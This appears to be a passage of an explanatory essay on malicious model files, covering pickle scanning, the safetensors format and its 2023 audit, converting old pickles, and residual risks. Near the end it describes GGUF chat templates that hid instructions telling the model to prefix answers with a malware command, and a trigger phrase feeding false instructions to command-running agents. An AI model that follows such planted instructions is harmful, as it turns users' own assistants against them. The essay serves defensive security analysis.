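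The tools could detect inserted attacks, but they also raised false alarms and had blind spots, so Nice concluded that a single tool is too brittle to decide which models a company admits. Requiring a file to pass all four tools would make a company less likely to admit an attack, but it would not guarantee that a particular accepted file is safe.

The conditions for a sound allowlist are easier to meet inside a company than on a public site. The company knows which libraries its employees use and can fix their versions. It can keep a short list of allowed functions for each library, check every pickle against the right list, and have a reviewer examine any that fail. Based on the survey by Kellas and colleagues, a company that used PyTorch's default list might have to review models from about one in six or seven popular pickle-only repositories. The reviewer would also need the skill to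 tell a harmless use of getattr from an attack.

JFrog and Checkmarx disagree about how much a scanner is worth, but both advise organisations to use safetensors instead of pickle. Changing formats doesn't stop attackers from looking for other ways in. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The main campaign hid its malware in GGUF, a format that many people choose because it isn't pickle.

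## Would giving up executable formats remove the problem?

Giving up executable formats would prevent model files from specifying which functions the loading program calls, so scanners would no longer have to predict what those calls do. Harmful content could still reach users in other ways, such as in Python files stored beside the weights. There would also still be many old pickle files that people want to load.

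### The argument for simple formats

When Trail of Bits introduced Fickling in 2021, it wrote that the ideal solution was to avoid pickle altogether. A model's weights are named numbers, which ordinary data formats such as JSON can store. PyTorch could already put the weights into a plain dictionary, but it had no way to save the model's structure, such as the number and type of its layers, as data. Trail of Bits suggested adding one. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, already worked without pickle.

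Trail of Bits had raised its concerns with PyTorch's maintainers that January. The maintainers said they would consider adding warnings, but that users had to make sure a model came from a trustworthy source. Trail of Bits thought this was not enough. Attackers publish packages under names that resemble popular ones, and they can insert code into a genuine model file while the published source code still looks harmless.

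A more general argument comes from language-theoretic security, which applies the theory of formal languages to the data that programs read. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that nobody can secure a system in practice if its valid inputs are hard to parse. It proposes that an input format should have no more computing power than its job requires, because an attacker can use whatever power it has. It also says that all programs reading a format must interpret it identically.

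Their evidence for the second rule includes the certificates that prove a website's identity. When a certificate listed several site names, one widely used library read only the first, Internet Explorer also accepted the certificate for two of the others, and Firefox accepted it for any site. Anyone who checked only the first name could approve a certificate that let its owner impersonate a bank. Scanners that unpack a model archive differently from the loader fail in the same way. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe exactly the same inputs for the simplest formats, but for more complex ones that question is undecidable too.

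*Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages*, a set of slides, recommends formats so simple that every syntactically valid file is safe to process. Pickle is not such a format. Splitting a pickle into opcodes is easy, but a valid pickle can still delete the user's files.

Weights do not have to be a program to do their job. Saving them as one gives the developer only convenience, and it creates the whole difficulty of checking programs. Browsers safely run WebAssembly programs written by strangers, which suggests that an input with computing power can still have a sound check, but web applications, unlike weights, have to be programs.

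### How safetensors works

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to replace pickle for storing weights. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the library, each file has three parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| First 8 bytes | the length of the header |
| Header | JSON text that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions |
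| Rest of the file | the tensors' numbers, one tensor after another |

The header may also contain free-form notes, but only as text.

The documentation's example is a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256. It has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, so it must take up exactly 8,192 bytes. If it starts at position 0, it has to end at position 8,192, where the next tensor begins. A program can check a whole file like this:

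1. Read the header's length, and refuse the file if the header is over 100 megabytes or runs past the end of the file.
2. Parse the header, and refuse the file if a name appears twice or a number type is unknown.
3. For each tensor, multiply out the shape and compare the result with the space between its start and end.
4. Check that the tensors follow one another without gaps or overlaps, and that the last one ends where the file ends.

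Each step takes a limited amount of work, so the check always finishes. It accepts every valid file and no others, so it is sound and complete. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the check concerns only the file's text and some arithmetic. The result is also the same on every machine, since the file contains no names for Python to look up.

This establishes that a file is valid. A valid file is safe only if the loader does nothing beyond what the format describes, which is to copy numbers into memory. That assumption is about one short program. When Hugging Face wrote its comparison, the safetensors library had about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for H5.

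### What the safetensors audit found

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside review of the safetensors library before making it their default. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and found ten problems (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). They rated none as high severity, three as medium, and most of the others as low or informational. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* adds that the audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

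Several of the problems were gaps in the four-step check above. The library didn't confirm that the last tensor ended where the file ended, so anyone could add data after it. This allowed polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once. One program might load such a file as a safetensors model and another as a different model in Keras format. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their own report both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

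The multiplication in step 3 could also go wrong. A calculator that kept only the last three digits of each result would give 40 × 50 as 000, so a tensor with 40 rows and 50 columns would appear to need no space. The library could handle far larger numbers, but its results could overflow in the same way, so a file could list a huge tensor and still pass the size check. Any program that later tried to read the missing numbers would crash. The library is written in Rust, which checks each such access, so the mistake was much less dangerous than the memory flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader.

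The auditors also found that programs could interpret a header differently if it listed the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such a file. Python's JSON parser keeps the second entry and a popular Go parser keeps the first, so the same file could load different weights depending on the parser. Even a very simple format had broken Sassaman and colleagues' second rule, because the JSON standard doesn't define how to handle repeated names.

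Hugging Face fixed nine of the ten problems within about a month. The tenth was an informational finding that the library accepts empty tensors, and Hugging Face kept that behavior because PyTorch produces them. It addressed repeated names by clarifying the specification to forbid them, with a note that some parsers may not enforce this. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a binary layout from which a tool could generate matching parsers in any language, but safetensors still uses JSON.

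A week's review can't show that no flaws remain in a safetensors loader, but the loader is small enough that a proof would be realistic. Morrisett and colleagues produced a similar proof for their Native Client checker, so EleutherAI was too pessimistic, for a program this small, when it wrote that proving the absence of flaws is impossible. A proof for pickle would be harder because it would have to cover every function that a pickle may call.

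### How much pickle is still in use

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9 percent of popular repositories, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles. But the 44.9 percent overstates how many people depend on the format. About four in five downloads from repositories with pickles were from ones that also offered safetensors, and Hugging Face's Transformers library loads the safetensors file when it can.

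The 9.3 percent that Qin and colleagues found covers only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the two figures don't measure a fall. An imaginary site shows that both could be roughly true on the same day:

| Repositories on the site | Total | With pickles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year old | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Created in the past year | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
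| All | 12,000 | 5,200 | 43% |

The two teams also identified pickles differently. Kellas and colleagues went by file extensions, while Qin and colleagues checked the files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and excluded 580 that turned out not to need pickle. The low figure still suggests that most developers of popular new models now choose other formats. Someone would have to repeat one of the counts with the same method to find out how fast pickle is disappearing. Kellas and colleagues compared ten counts over about two years, and monthly downloads of repositories with pickles were still rising in the last one.

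PyTorch is one reason that pickle persists. Its ordinary functions for saving and loading use pickle by default, according to its May 2026 documentation. Kellas and colleagues write that converting between formats sometimes causes problems, and that developers who convert a model often keep the pickle for older software.

PyTorch's default format may change. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced in April that an independent foundation had taken over the project, and that the safetensors developers were working with PyTorch's team so that PyTorch could save models in the format. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), one of its executives calls safetensors a "de facto standard for open-weight model distribution". Speed has also helped the format spread. Hugging Face reports that loading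 BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors instead of 10 minutes.

Some pickles contain things that safetensors can't hold, such as objects of a library's own classes. By default, PyTorch's restricted loader would block at least one model in 15.4 percent of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed, which gives a rough idea of how common such pickles are. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month, so people would notice if they were dropped. The models in the other 85 percent consist of tensors and a few basic types, so most could probably move to safetensors with little loss.

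Software that prefers safetensors but loads a pickle when it finds nothing else doesn't protect its users from an attacker who publishes a repository containing only a pickle. To give up pickle completely, users need software that refuses to load pickles, so they also need some way to deal with old pickle files.

### Changing the file instead of judging it

Converting an old pickle avoids the question of whether the pickle is harmless. The converter copies the weights to a new file and discards the rest.

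Security engineers use a similar method, called content disarm and reconstruction, for documents and email attachments. They rewrite every incoming file, whether or not it looks suspicious, and keep only the parts known to be safe. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) applies this method to pickles. The user first sets rules for which functions a pickle may call and with which arguments. A modified unpickler checks each REDUCE against these rules. It can skip a forbidden call and keep loading the rest of the file, whereas an ordinary restricted loader would stop loading altogether. It then saves what is left as a new pickle or a safetensors file.

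Gilkarov and Dubin tested the method on 129 harmless PyTorch models and on 61 malicious files from Hugging Face. All the harmless models loaded correctly. The method blocked every attack, and 9 of the 26 malicious plain pickles and 10 of the 35 malicious PyTorch files still loaded afterwards. Two older restricted loaders also blocked every attack but couldn't load any of the 61 files.

So the method saved something from about a third of the malicious files. The failures may not matter much, since a file that contains only an attack has nothing worth saving. The perfect blocking score calls for the same caution as a scanner's score, because it comes from known attacks and depends entirely on the rules. One of the example rule sets blocks functions that Fickling flags as dangerous, so it could have the same gaps as any other blocklist.

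Those gaps matter less if the new file is in safetensors format. An attack that gets past the rules then runs once, on the machine that does the conversion, and the people who download the new file are safe from it. If the new file is another pickle, the attack may survive the conversion and reach them too.

Attackers can target the converter used to move models out of an executable format. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the conversion script supplied with safetensors loaded each pickle without restrictions, so an attacker could upload a malicious model and wait for someone to convert it. The auditors didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, so they left the severity undetermined. They later listed the problem as resolved, although Hugging Face had only added a warning and a request for confirmation.

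The security company HiddenLayer examined Hugging Face's conversion service. To the best of its knowledge, the safetensors format is safe to load because the files contain no executable code. But according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, HiddenLayer's researchers also demonstrated how to compromise safetensors, starting with a malicious PyTorch model.

An attacker who controls the converter can change the weights it writes. The output would still be a valid safetensors file, so checking the format would not reveal the change. If the same machine converted other people's models, the attacker could alter those too. A safer service would convert each file on a temporary machine with no network access or stored passwords, and delete the machine afterwards.

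Many models can be converted without being loaded. PyTorch's archives keep the numbers outside the pickle, so a converter could trace the opcodes to work out the tensors' names and shapes, then copy the numbers, without importing or calling anything the pickle refers to. It would refuse any pickle that used functions it didn't recognise. This would work for models that need only the tensor-building functions on PyTorch's default list, but not for a YOLO model with its own classes.

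### Harmful content outside the pickle

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code that uses them. For well-known types of model, an installed library provides that code. For others, the developer may put Python files in the repository, and the user's software may download and run them. A user who switches from pickle to safetensors may therefore still run code from the model's repository.

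Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run a repository's custom code only if the user agrees, but the flaws found in diffusers in 2026 bypassed that safeguard. Mascellino explains that they all arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case, the two steps looked for different files. In another, an attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them. Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May 2026 that checks for custom code as it loads, as a restricted loader does for pickles. Since the malicious code was in Python files, storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped.

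GGUF isn't strictly a data-only format, because many GGUF files include a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. Widely used software runs the template in a restricted language that can't access the operating system. The attackers whom Düzgün found in his scan of 3.27 million repositories didn't need that access, because their templates added text to the conversation that the user never saw.

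In the main campaign, this text instructed the model to begin its answers with a command for the user to run. The command unpacked a malicious program that the attackers had stored in the same file, after the last tensor, in a part that loading software does not read. The attackers changed the templates only after uploading the files, so a scan of the templates on the first day would have found nothing wrong. In a second campaign, a trigger phrase made the template insert false instructions for AI agents that can run commands.

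Safetensors would have stopped only part of this. Its loader rejects files with extra data at the end because of a fix made after the 2023 audit. But safetensors repositories often include the same kind of chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can alter just as easily. Düzgün's own tool, which he promotes in the same article, rebuilds GGUF files without the hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged.

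Numbers that look harmless can also corrupt memory. PyTorch warns that this may happen even after a file has loaded correctly. Its example is a sparse tensor, which stores only some of its values along with their positions. If a position lies outside the tensor, a program that uses it without checking may read or write the wrong part of memory. Safetensors doesn't check the values it stores, so the program that uses them must check them.

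### Do these problems weaken the case?

Most of these problems already exist in repositories that use pickle, because those repositories can also contain Python files and a chat template. Removing the pickle eliminates the risk it adds but leaves the others unchanged.

The case for giving up pickle would be weaker if developers then published more Python files. This could happen with models such as YOLO that depend on their own classes, and neither survey of formats counted such files. Even so, separating the code from the weights helps, because people can read a Python file more easily than a pickle and can read the weights without running it. They can't do this with Python's normal unpickler, which reads the weights by running the pickle's program.

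Parser bugs in safer formats only slightly weaken the case for giving up executable ones. Fixing a bug in the safetensors library protects everyone who installs the new version. But a pickle that calls a function chosen by its maker is using the format as designed, and no fix can prevent that without also breaking some harmless models.

Some attackers would also switch to templates and code files if executable formats disappeared, so the total number of attacks would fall by less than today's figures suggest. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models among all public repositories, or one per 650,000 repositories, while Ali and Case found one malicious model in about 2,600. The two searches looked for different things, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but attackers do seem to have used executable formats far more. Those who switched to templates would have a harder job, because they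 would have to persuade a person or an AI agent to run a command, whereas a malicious pickle only has to be loaded.

The main argument against abandoning executable formats is that many existing models already use them. Kellas and colleagues expect pickles to remain a risk on Hugging Face for the next few years, and many old models have no maintainer who will convert them. Developers can stop producing pickles now, but anyone who still needs an old one has to convert it in isolation or open it with a restricted loader.
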